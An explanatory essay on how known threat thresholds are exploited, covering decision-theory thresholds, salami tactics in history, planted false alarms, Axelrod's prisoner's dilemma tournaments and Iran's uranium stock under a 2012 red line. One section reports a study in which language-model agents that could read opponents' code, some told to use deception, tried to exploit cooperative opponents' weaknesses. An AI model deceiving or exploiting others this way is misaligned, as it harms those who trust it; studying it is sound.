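# How Known Threat Thresholds Are Exploited: Salami Tactics and Provoked False Alarms

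## What a threat threshold is and the two ways to exploit it

A threat threshold is the level of evidence or harm above which an agent treats another agent's conduct as hostile and responds to it. A state needs one to decide which border incidents warrant a military response, a bank needs one to decide which card payments to block, and the operators of a chemical plant need one to tell a drifting sensor from sabotage. The agent that holds the threshold, called the defender, must decide whether to respond or wait based on imperfect evidence of the other agent's intentions.

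A defender that responds to an innocent agent raises a false alarm, and one that waits while a hostile agent proceeds misses an attack. Decision theory sets the threshold to minimize the average combined harm from these two mistakes. This works well enough until others adjust their behavior to the threshold. An adversary, meaning an agent that encroaches on the defender, can use salami tactics, which are repeated encroachments that each stay just below the threshold. A third party that wants the defender to act against someone else can provoke a false alarm by staging signals that push an innocent agent above the threshold.

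### How sure, and how much harm

"Threshold" can mean either how sure the defender must be that the other agent is hostile or how much harm that agent must do before a response is worthwhile, and the two are easy to confuse.

The first has an exact solution. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive it for computer programs that sort cases into two classes, and the derivation carries over unchanged. Let p be the probability that the other agent is hostile, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Responding then costs, on average, (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Waiting costs p times the cost of a missed attack. Responding is no dearer than waiting when

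p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

If a false alarm causes a loss of 90 and a missed attack a loss of 10, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9. A defender who is 80% sure of an attack should wait, because the expected loss is 0.2 × 90 = 18 from responding and only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from waiting. If the two losses are swapped, the threshold drops to 0.1. Airport security is roughly in this position, since searching an innocent passenger does much less harm than missing a bomb.

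It can be right to act against someone who is probably innocent. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. In his illustrative figures, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by annoying an honest customer, earns 2% on an honest payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore refuse a $20 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 34%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches about 4%, so a thief who knew these thresholds would make small purchases.

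The second threshold is the amount of harm that triggers a response, and it applies even when the defender is certain of the threat. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that no country is likely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, however sacred the border. Maass (2021) argues more formally in *Salami Tactics* that a rival state accepts a loss when its losses from retaliating would exceed the present and future influence it expects to save by doing so.

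Elkan's framework shows how the two thresholds are related. His formula holds only if, in each case, the wrong decision causes a greater loss than the right one. If responding to a real encroachment causes a greater loss than tolerating it, this condition fails, and the policy with the smallest loss is never to respond, even when the encroachment is certain. The strength of the evidence therefore makes no difference below the harm threshold.

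### Ten encroachments

Suppose a defender loses 10 units by responding to an encroachment and 9 by letting it pass, and knows exactly who is responsible. It lets the first encroachment pass because responding would lose it more, and it makes the same choice each time for the same reason. After ten encroachments it has lost 90 units, nine times what it would have lost by responding once. Better intelligence would not have helped, because the defender was never mistaken about the facts.

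A defender who considers the whole series should respond at the start if one response would end it, since that would cost 10 and save 90. If each response only undoes the latest encroachment and the adversary returns the next month, ten responses cost 100 to save 90, and the defender is right not to respond. The choice therefore depends largely on what the defender expects a response to prevent. If the first response recovers the 9 and might also prevent the loss of the remaining 81, a chance of just over 1 in 81 of preventing that further loss is enough to justify responding.

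The defender is worse off when the adversary's gain cannot be reversed. A fait accompli is a change made without the other side's consent, which that side must then accept or take losses to reverse. If reversal is impossible, a response can prevent only future losses, and it is worthwhile only if the chance of preventing the other nine encroachments exceeds 10 in 81, about 12%. The case for responding also weakens as the series goes on. After the eighth of ten irreversible encroachments, the defender has lost 72 and has only 18 left to save. After the ninth, it has 9 left, and a response would lose more than it saves even if it were sure to work. The losses already suffered make the defender want to respond, but they don't affect whether a response is worthwhile.

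This is why an adversary is careful about how each step looks. Maass lists a rival's low fear of future predation among the conditions that favour salami tactics, and notes that an expanding state has good reason to present each gain as legitimate and limited. This can fail, because long rivalry tends to make leaders overestimate each other's ambitions, and frequent or brazen steps reveal the pattern.

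The name "salami tactics" comes from postwar Hungary, where the Smallholders' Party won an absolute majority in November 1945 and the Communists won 17% of the vote. In *How we took over Hungary*, a translated party lecture, the Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi (1952) explained how his party took power anyway. In March 1946 a demonstration of more than 40,000 workers pressed the Smallholders into expelling 21 of their deputies, and the Communists went on forcing out individuals and groups after that. "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'", Rákosi said. He also described something close to a threshold. Before each demand the party gauged the likely reactions, and it started with modest demands where it could, so that its opponents would not join forces. It asked for government control of the banks before nationalization of the largest ones, and for the mines before the machine factories. The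 exception was the state security service, which the party controlled completely from the first day.

This is a victor's account of a tactic backed by an army. *Time* magazine, reporting on Rákosi's text in April 1952, quoted his remark that no open armed revolt was possible while Soviet troops were in the country, which means his opponents risked a great deal by responding. Rákosi also may not have coined the phrase. *Salami Tactics*, Barry Popik's web entry on its history, reproduces a dictionary citation from June 1947 in which people in Budapest were already saying that Rákosi had eaten the last of the salami.

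Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War. He wrote that salami tactics "were invented by a child" who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades. A state does the same when it begins an intrusion on a scale "too small to provoke a reaction" and gradually enlarges it. Schelling's intruder also exploits the evidence threshold by pretending, if anyone challenges a stopped convoy or an overflight, that it was accidental or unauthorized. If nobody challenges it, the act becomes a precedent.

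One remedy for salami tactics is to ensure that an attacker can't gain anything useful with a small step. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, imagines the Soviet Union taking West Berlin through advisers, training exercises, border incidents and a closed road, with no single act that plainly counts as an invasion. He argues that American troops stationed in Europe made such a quiet advance much harder, because an attacker would have had to come in strength and fight them. The troops also committed the United States in advance to a response it might not want to carry out when the time came.

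### A planted clue

The third party must do the opposite and push an innocent agent over the evidence threshold. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, determines how much staging this takes. Under this rule, the odds of hostility after a clue equal the odds before it multiplied by the clue's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the clue if the suspect is hostile divided by the probability of finding it if the suspect is innocent.

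Suppose the defender with a threshold of 0.9 already puts the probability that an innocent agent is hostile at 0.8. That is odds of 4 to 1, and the threshold corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the planted clue needs a likelihood ratio of 9/4, or 2.25. A clue that the defender would expect to find with 45% of hostile agents and 20% of innocent ones is strong enough, because 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, and 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.9. This is weak evidence by any ordinary standard, since it turns up with one innocent agent in five, but it suffices because the defender was already close to its threshold.

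| Suspicion before the clue | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81 |
| 0.50 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 2.25 |
| 0.85 | 1.59 |

A sensible third party therefore picks a victim whom the defender already distrusts. It can also influence the defender's estimates of prior probabilities and costs instead of the evidence. Ling and Sheng note that these are interchangeable in the response rule, so doubling the odds of hostility has the same effect as doubling the cost of a missed attack. If someone persuades the defender that a missed attack would cost 20 instead of 10, the threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.82, and a clue with a ratio of 1.125 is enough to cross it.

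The third party can instead plant two clues. If each has a ratio of 1.5, a defender who treats them as independent multiplies the ratios to get 2.25, but the clues are not independent if the same party planted both. Elkan describes a similar fault in naive Bayesian classifiers, which assume that the features of a case are independent within each class and tend to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 assessments by some 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were also overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly, so the fault is at least partly correctable. If an official's stated 0.9 is really worth 0.75, applying the rule correctly still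 gives the wrong answer, because in the example above a response costs 22.5 on average and waiting costs 7.5.

A defender can allow for the possibility that a clue was planted. Suppose it believes there is a 10% chance that someone would plant this clue whatever the suspect's real intentions. It should then expect to see the clue with 50.5% of hostile agents and 28% of innocent ones. The ratio falls to 1.8, and suspicion rises only to 0.88, short of the threshold. But a genuine clue of the same kind now falls short too, which benefits hostile agents.

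### Moving the threshold, and what the exploiter must know

Changing the level has the same problem. If the evidence threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the planted clue needs a ratio of 4.75, but a hostile agent can leave more evidence behind without drawing a response. If the threshold falls to 0.75, the innocent agent at 0.8 draws a response even when no one plants evidence. Slantchev points out that an automatic warning system sensitive enough to react when it must will sometimes react to an innocent event, such as a stray satellite falling into the atmosphere.

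The harm threshold behaves in much the same way. If the defender finds a less burdensome response, at 5 instead of 10, the adversary can shrink each encroachment from 9 to 4, but then needs 23 of them to take what ten took before. This gives the defender more time but causes more quarrels over accidental trespasses. Only evidence that better separates hostile from innocent agents reduces both kinds of error at once, and an exploiter will try to spoil that evidence too. Elkan calculates how a probability should change with the share of hostile cases by assuming that the pattern of evidence within the hostile and innocent groups stays the same. That pattern changes in the hostile group when an adversary studies the threshold, and in the innocent group when a third party plants clues.

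To do either, the exploiter has to know the threshold at least roughly. An adversary who believes the limit is 10 when it is 8 will send a 9 and meet a response. The exploiter also has to know what the defender measures. Schelling mentions the "volunteers" whom Soviet-bloc countries sent into trouble spots to intervene without quite invoking the other side's commitment. Finally, the exploiter has to know when the defender restarts the count. Ten encroachments of 9 pass under a limit of 10 only because the defender starts from zero each time. A cumulative detector, an alarm rule that adds up small deviations over time, would reach 18 after the second. If the defender remembers past encroachments, the adversary must learn for how long. The third party has a similar problem, since two weak clues add up only if the defender still remembers the first when it finds the second.

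Sometimes the defender announces all this. Otherwise the exploiter can probe, and Maass notes that even a failed fait accompli may reveal what the rival cares about.

### Concealed and randomized thresholds

Both abuses depend on knowing the threshold, so a defender may try to keep it secret by concealing or randomizing it. A concealed threshold is fixed but undisclosed. A randomized threshold is one the defender draws anew each period from a probability distribution, which may be public even though the draw is secret.

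Outsiders can learn about a secret fixed threshold by testing it, but past responses don't help them predict a threshold that is redrawn at random. Suppose the defender responds to any encroachment above its threshold, and outsiders know only that the threshold lies between 5 and 15. If the defender has secretly fixed it at 10, an encroachment of 9 passes, and the adversary learns that 9 will pass again. If the defender draws a new threshold each month, with every value from 5 to 15 equally likely, an encroachment of 9 meets a response four months in ten, and the fact that it passed in March reveals nothing about April. The randomizing defender must also commit to acting on whatever number it draws. If it draws a 6, it must answer an encroachment of 7, at a cost of 10, and if it draws a 14, it must let a 13 pass.

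Schelling gives rough examples of two kinds of uncertainty about a threshold, without naming them separately. The first is deliberate vagueness about where the line is. In 1958 President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles announced that an attack on Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast, might or might not bring an American response, depending on whether it looked like part of an assault on Formosa (Taiwan). The second kind comes from chance. Schelling suggests that a country without reliable trip-wires might manage with "an occasional booby trap placed at random". Many real thresholds fit neither description, because the defender has never worked out where its own line is.

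## Tit for Two Tats: a fixed tolerance among computer programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, a game from game theory, every encroachment is the same size and both players know what it is worth. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two self-interested players who meet only once will both defect and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

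If two players meet repeatedly, each can answer a defection in the next round, and cooperation may then benefit both. This works only if nobody knows which round is the last. If the players know, both defect in that round because they have no later cooperation to lose. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

A player in the repeated game therefore needs a threat threshold, a rule for which defections to answer. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so it answers every defection. Tit for Two Tats defects only after two defections in a row, so anyone who knows this can take advantage of its tolerance for single defections.

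### Axelrod's two tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod set such rules against each other around 1980 and described the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a game of 200 rounds. Each of the fourteen entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit for Tat, which Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted, won with an average of 504 points a game. Two programs that cooperated in every round would earn 600 each. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for a program that is never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. Each averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

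Axelrod sent Tit for Two Tats to prospective contestants as a sample entry, but nobody submitted it. He later found that it would have won. He concluded that even expert strategists gave too little weight to forgiveness, meaning a program's willingness to cooperate after the other player has defected.

He sent this analysis to everyone who entered the second tournament. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) first reported the results. The 62 new entries came from six countries. Entrants knew only that each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so they could not plan to defect in the final round. This time the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith submitted Tit for Two Tats. It came 24th, and Tit for Tat won again.

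The contestants had drawn two different lessons from the first tournament. Thirty-nine of the 62 entries were nice, and nearly all of those were at least somewhat forgiving. Other contestants reasoned that if so many programs would be forgiving, they could gain by exploiting them.

### How to exploit a tolerance of one defection

Suppose a program defects in every odd round and cooperates in every even one. It never defects twice in a row, so Tit for Two Tats always cooperates. The alternating program earns 5 and 3 points in turn, an average of 4 a round, while Tit for Two Tats earns 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. Over 200 rounds, the alternating program earns 800 points and Tit for Two Tats earns 300, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each 600. Tit for Two Tats can be exploited this way because it restarts its count of defections after each cooperative move.

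More tolerance makes this worse. If a program waits for three defections in a row, the adversary can defect in two of every three rounds and earn 4.33 a round, while the defender earns 1. If the program waits for four, the defender earns 0.75 and would do better if both sides always defected.

David Gladstein's entry, Tester, used almost exactly this exploit. Tester had no advance information about which program it was playing, so it defected in the first round to test the response. If the opponent ever defected, Tester cooperated and then played Tit for Tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperated in the second and third rounds and defected in every other round after that. It therefore settled into the alternation that earns 4 a round against Tit for Two Tats.

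Tester lost only one point by finding out that Tit for Tat would retaliate. It earned 5 in the first round and 0 in the second, when two rounds of cooperation would have earned 6, and the two programs cooperated from then on. Tit for Two Tats would have gained almost nothing by concealing its rule from an adversary that could test it while losing so little.

Tester also exploited three programs with no fixed tolerance, all versions of a program by Leslie Downing. That program estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and to defection, then made the choice it expected to score best in the long term. Axelrod found that all three versions calculated they should keep cooperating with an opponent that cooperated just over half the time. They never defected against Tester, although a single defection would have made it cooperate.

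Craig Feathers's entry, Tranquilizer, was closer to salami tactics. It usually cooperated for the first dozen or two dozen rounds and then tried one unprovoked defection. If the opponent went on cooperating, Tranquilizer defected more often. But as long as it averaged at least 2.25 points a round, it never defected twice in a row or in more than a quarter of all rounds. Against an opponent that never retaliates, defecting in one round out of four earns 3.5 points a round and leaves the opponent with 2.25. The alternating program earns more against such an opponent, but Tranquilizer's strategy can also work against programs that would retaliate against more frequent defections.

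Neither exploiter did well overall. Tranquilizer came 27th and Tester 46th, and each scored higher than Tit for Tat against fewer than a third of the programs. Many opponents punished them heavily enough to wipe out the gains. One entry in the first tournament, for example, defected forever after a single defection by its opponent, and a program that tests it loses about 2 points in every remaining round. Axelrod also simulated a series of later tournaments in which successful programs became more common. Programs that relied on exploiting others declined once the programs they exploited had disappeared. These results offer little reassurance to a defender who faces one adversary indefinitely.

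The exact ranks are less certain than the rules. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original Fortran programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Tester rose from 46th to 36th. Danny Champion's program fell from 2nd to 12th after the researchers corrected a bug in it.

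Champion's program shows that a fixed limit can still be exploited when defections are counted over the whole game. After round 25, the program answered a defection only if the opponent had cooperated in less than 60% of rounds so far, and even then only with some probability. An adversary who knew this could cooperate for 25 rounds and then defect in two rounds out of every five without ever triggering a response. From then on, the adversary would average 3.8 points a round and Champion's program 1.8.

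### One false signal between two Tit for Tat programs

An adversary that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages only 2.5 points a round against Tit for Tat, less than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. But Tit for Tat fails when a program misreads a move. Suppose programs A and B both play Tit for Tat and have been cooperating, until B records A's cooperative move in round 10 as a defection. B defects in round 11 while A still cooperates. In round 12, A defects in response, while B cooperates because A cooperated in round 11. They then keep taking turns defecting, with no way to stop, and each earns 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5.

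A second false signal can do more damage. One program still cooperates in each round of this retaliation, and if the other misreads that move as a defection, both defect from then on and earn 1 a round. A third party can therefore permanently end cooperation between two cooperative programs by falsifying two moves.

A real game from the first tournament went the same way, although its defections were deliberate. Joss, a variant of Tit for Tat, defected 10% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. When it did so against Tit for Tat in round 6, the two programs began alternating defections. After it did so again in round 25, both defected in every remaining round. The game ended 241 to 236, and each program scored less than half of what it would have if both had cooperated throughout.

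Honest mistakes are enough to cause this. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that errors, however rare, drastically reduce Tit for Tat's performance. If the programs are as likely to mistake defection for cooperation as the reverse, two Tit for Tat programs in a very long game spend equal time in all four combinations of moves. They then average (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 each, the same as two programs that choose at random, and rarer errors only delay the decline to this score.

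Tit for Two Tats avoids this trouble because it ignores a single false signal. If a third party falsifies two moves in a row, one program defects once, the other does not retaliate, and mutual cooperation resumes. The same tolerance that an adversary can exploit therefore protects the program against provoked false alarms.

Knight and colleagues also reran the second tournament with a 1% chance that any move would be reversed. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and Tit for Tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program came 10th. It normally plays much like Tit for Tat, but it has routines to break out of alternating retaliation and mutual defection, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent is defecting too much. The researchers caution that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since many contestants would have written different programs if they had expected errors.

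### Forgiving at random

Molander found that some unconditional generosity repairs Tit for Tat without exposing it to exploitation. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a rule of this kind, Generous Tit for Tat, which always cooperates after the other player has cooperated. After a defection, it cooperates with probability g and otherwise retaliates. Because the defender makes a new random choice after each defection, this is a simple kind of randomized threshold. The operator of an industrial alarm can use the same idea.

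To see how large g can safely be, consider the alternating adversary again. In the rounds when it defects, Generous Tit for Tat is responding to the cooperative move before and cooperates, so the adversary earns 5. In the rounds when the adversary cooperates, Generous Tit for Tat is responding to a defection. It forgives with probability g, which gives the adversary 3, and otherwise it retaliates, which gives the adversary 0. The adversary's average is therefore

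(5 + 3g)/2.

Cooperating in every round earns 3 per round, or 6 over two rounds. Alternating earns 5 + 3g over two rounds, which is no more than cooperating every time if g is at most 1/3.

The adversary could also defect in every round, earning 5 whenever the defender forgives and 1 whenever the defender retaliates, an average of 1 + 4g. This exceeds 3 only if g is above 1/2, so the limit of 1/3 already keeps the average below 3. Generous Tit for Tat responds only to the last move, so over a long game no plan can do better than the best of three simple ones: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate.

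The same forgiveness also ends feuds. After a false signal, one of the two programs is due to retaliate in each round, but with probability g it cooperates instead, which restores mutual cooperation. If g is 1/3, a single false signal leads to two retaliations on average, and the chance of ten or more in a row is less than 2%. A smaller g is safer against exploitation but prolongs feuds, with an average of nine retaliations when g is 0.1.

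| Rule | Chance of forgiving a single defection | Alternating adversary earns | Defender earns | After one false signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Endless alternation |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 1/3 | 3 | 2.17 | Two retaliations on average |
| Tit for Two Tats | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | No retaliation |

The defender can publish g. At 1/3, an adversary who knows the rule earns the same on average by alternating as by cooperating. A defender should therefore choose a value slightly below 1/3, so that alternating earns less. As with any randomized threshold, the defender must also act on the result of each random draw.

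Generosity lowers the defender's score against an opponent that defects anyway. At g = 1/3, an alternating adversary gains nothing, but the defender's score still falls from 3 to 2.17. Against a program that always defects, the defender scores only 0.67, where Tit for Tat would score about 1. Whether generosity is worthwhile depends on how often false signals occur and how many opponents defect regardless of the consequences.

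Tolerance did little harm in one large tournament. Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's entries with a later set of programs and ran a tournament without errors. Generous Tit for Tat with g near 1/3 came third with 2.819 points a round, and Tit for Tat came fourth with 2.812. Nowak and Sigmund had earlier simulated a population that began with equal shares of 100 strategies. Programs close to constant defection nearly took over, then one close to Tit for Tat displaced them, and Generous Tit for Tat eventually replaced all the others.

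### When the bound fails

The limit of 1/3 depends on the payoffs, which the defender may not know outside a tournament. If defecting against a cooperator is worth 5.5 to the adversary, the safe limit drops to 1/6. If the defender still forgives a third of defections, an adversary that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 3.25 a round, more than it would get by always cooperating. The limit also assumes a long game. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, the game sometimes ends before the defender can punish a defection, which lowers the limit to about 0.26. In Axelrod's second tournament, that chance was about a third of 1%, so the effect is negligible.

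The calculation also covers only two players. If three or more play the same game and a defection harms all the others, the defender cannot punish a defector without punishing the innocent players too.

A third party who keeps sending false signals reduces the amount of forgiveness that is safe, even as the defender needs more of it. The defender sometimes retaliates against cooperation by mistake, so an adversary earns less by cooperating, and defecting becomes relatively more attractive. If a share q of each player's cooperative moves looks like defection, the highest safe rate of forgiveness is (1 − 2q)/(3 − 2q). When one in ten cooperative moves looks like defection, this limit falls to 2/7, about 0.29, and two programs that forgive at this rate earn 2.76 a round from each other. When half do, the limit is zero.

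### Language models that read each other's rules

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents exploit an opponent's rule when they can read it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had agents built on the language model Kimi K2 write programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, which each pair played ten times. Before writing a new program, each agent could read the code its opponent had used in the previous game, including any tolerance in it. The researchers told some agents to maximize their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped. A second model, GPT-4o, judged whether each new program was designed to exploit a weakness in the opponent's last one.

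The agents with permission to deceive made the most such attempts. Both they and the plain score-maximizers gained something by exploiting the cooperative agents, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate. The programs in the prisoner's dilemma became simpler over time, as the agents settled on variants of Tit for Tat that were hard to exploit.

Such an opponent is harder to exploit than one with a fixed tolerance. It can rewrite its program after every game, so a weakness an agent finds in the old code may be gone by the time the agent's new program runs. The agents may also have learned from their training data that Tit for Tat does well. The researchers acknowledge this possibility for strategy literature in general.

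In a separate test, the researchers gave language models the code of 239 programs and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time, even after the researchers removed comments and informative program names. The models were significantly less accurate on programs that made some of their choices at random.

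## Iran's uranium stockpile and the limit announced in 2012

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments could only cooperate or defect, so counting defections covered everything an opponent might do. But a state that announces a limit must choose which of a rival's many activities to count. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, chose Iran's stock of medium-enriched uranium. The stock stayed below his limit for more than a year, but meanwhile Iran installed thousands more centrifuges that could enlarge it.

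### A red line on a drawing of a bomb

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise this share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Power reactors typically need uranium enriched to up to 5%, and nuclear weapons need about 90%. Most of the work of reaching 90% is done by the time uranium reaches 20%, because nearly all the unwanted atoms have already been removed. Natural uranium contains about 139 other uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 20% contains four.

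In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, Netanyahu (2012) held up a drawing of a bomb and divided Iran's progress into three stages, for low, medium and high enrichment. He drew a red line before the end of the second stage, which he expected Iran to complete by the following spring or summer at its current rate. After that, he said, Iran would be a few months or even weeks from having enough highly enriched uranium for its first bomb. He predicted that Iran would back down when faced with a clear limit.

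Netanyahu placed the limit on enrichment because Israel could observe it. He said Iran could build a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, and intelligence agencies might never find it. Enrichment plants, by contrast, were the "only nuclear installations that we can definitely see and credibly target". He added that his facts came from public reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor declared nuclear sites. Iran's government could read the same reports and work out how much room it had left. It could also infer that an attack was unlikely for some months. According to The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for 'Clear Red Line' on Iran*, the speech seemed to pull back from any threat of an imminent strike.

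Netanyahu gave no figure in kilograms. Dore Gold, a former Israeli ambassador, took the limit to be enough uranium enriched to 20% for Iran to make its first bomb within months or weeks. Most accounts put that amount at 240 to 250 kg of gas, and Collina and Davenport (2013), in *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran*, used 250 kg. Six months earlier, however, the Arms Control Association's *The August 2012 IAEA Report on Iran* (2012) had given about 200 kg. Iran therefore knew its stock precisely, but knew the limit only to within about 50 kg.

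### Steady production and a slowly growing stock

Iran kept the stock down by converting some of the gas into uranium oxide, a solid used to make reactor fuel. The table shows Iran's uranium enriched to nearly 20%, from the last IAEA report before the speech, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2012), to the report of November 2013. The last two columns give the number of centrifuges at Iran's main enrichment plant at Natanz and its underground plant at Fordow.

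| Report | Total produced (kg) | Sent for conversion (kg) | Left as gas (kg) | Centrifuges at Natanz | Centrifuges at Fordow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189.4 | 96.3 | 91.4 (117) | 9,423 | 2,140 |
| November 2012 | 232.8 | 96.3 | 134.9 (149) | 10,414 | 2,784 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 111 | 167 | 12,849 | 2,710 |
| May 2013 | 324 | 140.8 | 182 | 14,244 | 2,710 |
| August 2013 | 372.5 | 185.1 | 185.8 | 16,424 | 2,710 |
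| November 2013 | 410.4 | 213.5 | about 196 | 16,428 | 2,710 |

The numbers in brackets correct for a change in the IAEA's method. In 2012 the agency treated gas in a cylinder attached to the conversion plant as if Iran had already used it. In 2013 it counted that gas as part of the stock. Collina and Davenport compared a figure from each method and calculated that the stock had grown by 32 kg between November 2012 and February 2013. Loehrke and Demus (2013), in *IAEA Iran Report*, put the growth at 18 to 19 kg, which matches the corrected figures.

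Iran kept producing about 15 kg a month. If it had converted none of it after the speech, its stock would have passed 250 kg around June 2013, when Netanyahu had expected it to. Instead, the stock grew by less than 4 kg between the May and August reports.

Meanwhile, the number of installed centrifuges at the two plants rose by about two thirds, from 11,563 to 19,138. The new total included 1,008 IR-2m centrifuges, a more advanced type that enriches uranium three to five times faster than the older IR-1, according to DW's *Iran 'installs' centrifuges* (2013). Most of the new machines were not in use. In August 2013, the IAEA (2013) found that Iran had never fed uranium into the IR-2m centrifuges at the main Natanz plant or into 12 of Fordow's 16 cascades, the groups of connected centrifuges that enrich uranium in steps.

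### How idle centrifuges bring the limit closer

The time Iran needed to cross the limit depended on two quantities:

time to cross = (limit − stock) / monthly growth of the stock.

The limit applied to the size of the stockpile but not to its growth rate. A hypothetical state whose stock is 50 kg below the limit would cross it in 3.3 months if the stock grew by 15 kg a month, or in 1.7 months if the state doubled that rate to 30 kg. On the day the state decided to speed up, its stock would be the same as if it had kept the slower rate.

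In November 2013, Iran was about 54 kg short of the 250 kg limit. If it had stopped converting gas and kept producing 15 kg a month, it would have reached the limit in about three and a half months. But it was using only 696 of Fordow's 2,710 centrifuges. If it had used all of them to make near-20% uranium, and the idle ones had worked as well as the others, its total output would have been about 46 kg a month. It could then have crossed the limit in about five weeks, which is less than the time between two quarterly reports, although inspectors visited the plants more often than that.

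The inspectors counted the centrifuges and published the totals, so Iran was not hiding its new capacity, but the limit did not apply to centrifuges. Unlike the small steps of ordinary salami tactics, an idle centrifuge adds nothing to the stock, so Iran could have installed any number of them without crossing the limit. Even a cumulative detector applied to the stock would have missed them.

Israel's reaction suggests that it cared about more than the size of the stock. In February 2013 Iran had 167 kg, well short of 250 kg, and the stock's growth had slowed. But Iran had begun installing IR-2m centrifuges, and Israel complained that Iran was continuing to "advance swiftly towards the red line", as JTA's *U.N. watchdog* (2013) reported.

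Iran could also move towards a bomb without enriching uranium. It was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak, and by August 2013 the reactor vessel was in place. Collina and Davenport point out that the spent fuel from such a reactor can yield plutonium, which can also be used in nuclear weapons.

### Did the limit change Iran's behaviour?

On one reading, the limit worked. Iran had enough uranium to cross it in the summer of 2013 but converted enough to stay below it. It converted uranium fastest between May and August, when the stock was already above 180 kg. The stock never reached 200 kg in any report, as one would expect if Iran wanted to stay below even the lower estimates of the limit.

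On the other reading, Iran assumed it could do anything the limit did not forbid. Iran gave up little by turning gas into oxide, because it could later reverse this, although doing so would take time and inspectors would probably notice. In exchange, it could add centrifuges without provoking an attack, which would shorten the time it needed for a later rush.

Both readings assume that the speech changed what Iran did, and there are reasons to doubt this. Iran began converting near-20% uranium on 17 December 2011, nine months before the speech. By the day before the speech, it had fed 82.7 kg into the process, an average of about 8.9 kg a month. From then until 19 August 2013, it averaged about 9.6 kg a month. If it had kept to the earlier rate, its stockpile in August 2013 would have been about 193 kg instead of 186 kg, still far below 250 kg. Iran also declared to the IAEA that it converted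 nothing in the first six weeks after the speech, which would be surprising if it were responding to the threat.

Iran was also already expanding its enrichment capacity before Netanyahu announced the limit. By August 2012 it had finished preparing space for 34 more cascades at Natanz and was working on space for another 54. Netanyahu complained in his speech that Iran had doubled the number of centrifuges at Fordow within a year. Iran's plans may have been the same without a limit on its stockpile.

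Iran said it converted the uranium because it needed fuel for research reactors. It had a reactor in Tehran that ran on 20% fuel, and in April 2011 the head of its atomic energy organization, Fereydoun Abbasi, reportedly said that Iran would build four or five more. This was well before Netanyahu announced his limit, so Iran did not invent the explanation in response to it.

The amounts of fuel only partly support this explanation. Iran had produced oxide containing 88.4 kg of uranium by November 2013, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2013). The fuel items it had made from enriched uranium for the Tehran reactor contained about 29 kg, or a third of that. The rest could have been a reserve for the planned reactors, an ordinary backlog in a new factory, or uranium that Iran wanted to keep out of the stockpile.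 Even the rapid conversion in the summer of 2013 is ambiguous, because the number of near-20% fuel assemblies Iran had sent to the reactor rose from 6 to 18 in the same period, and Hassan Rouhani, who favoured negotiations, won the presidential election that June.

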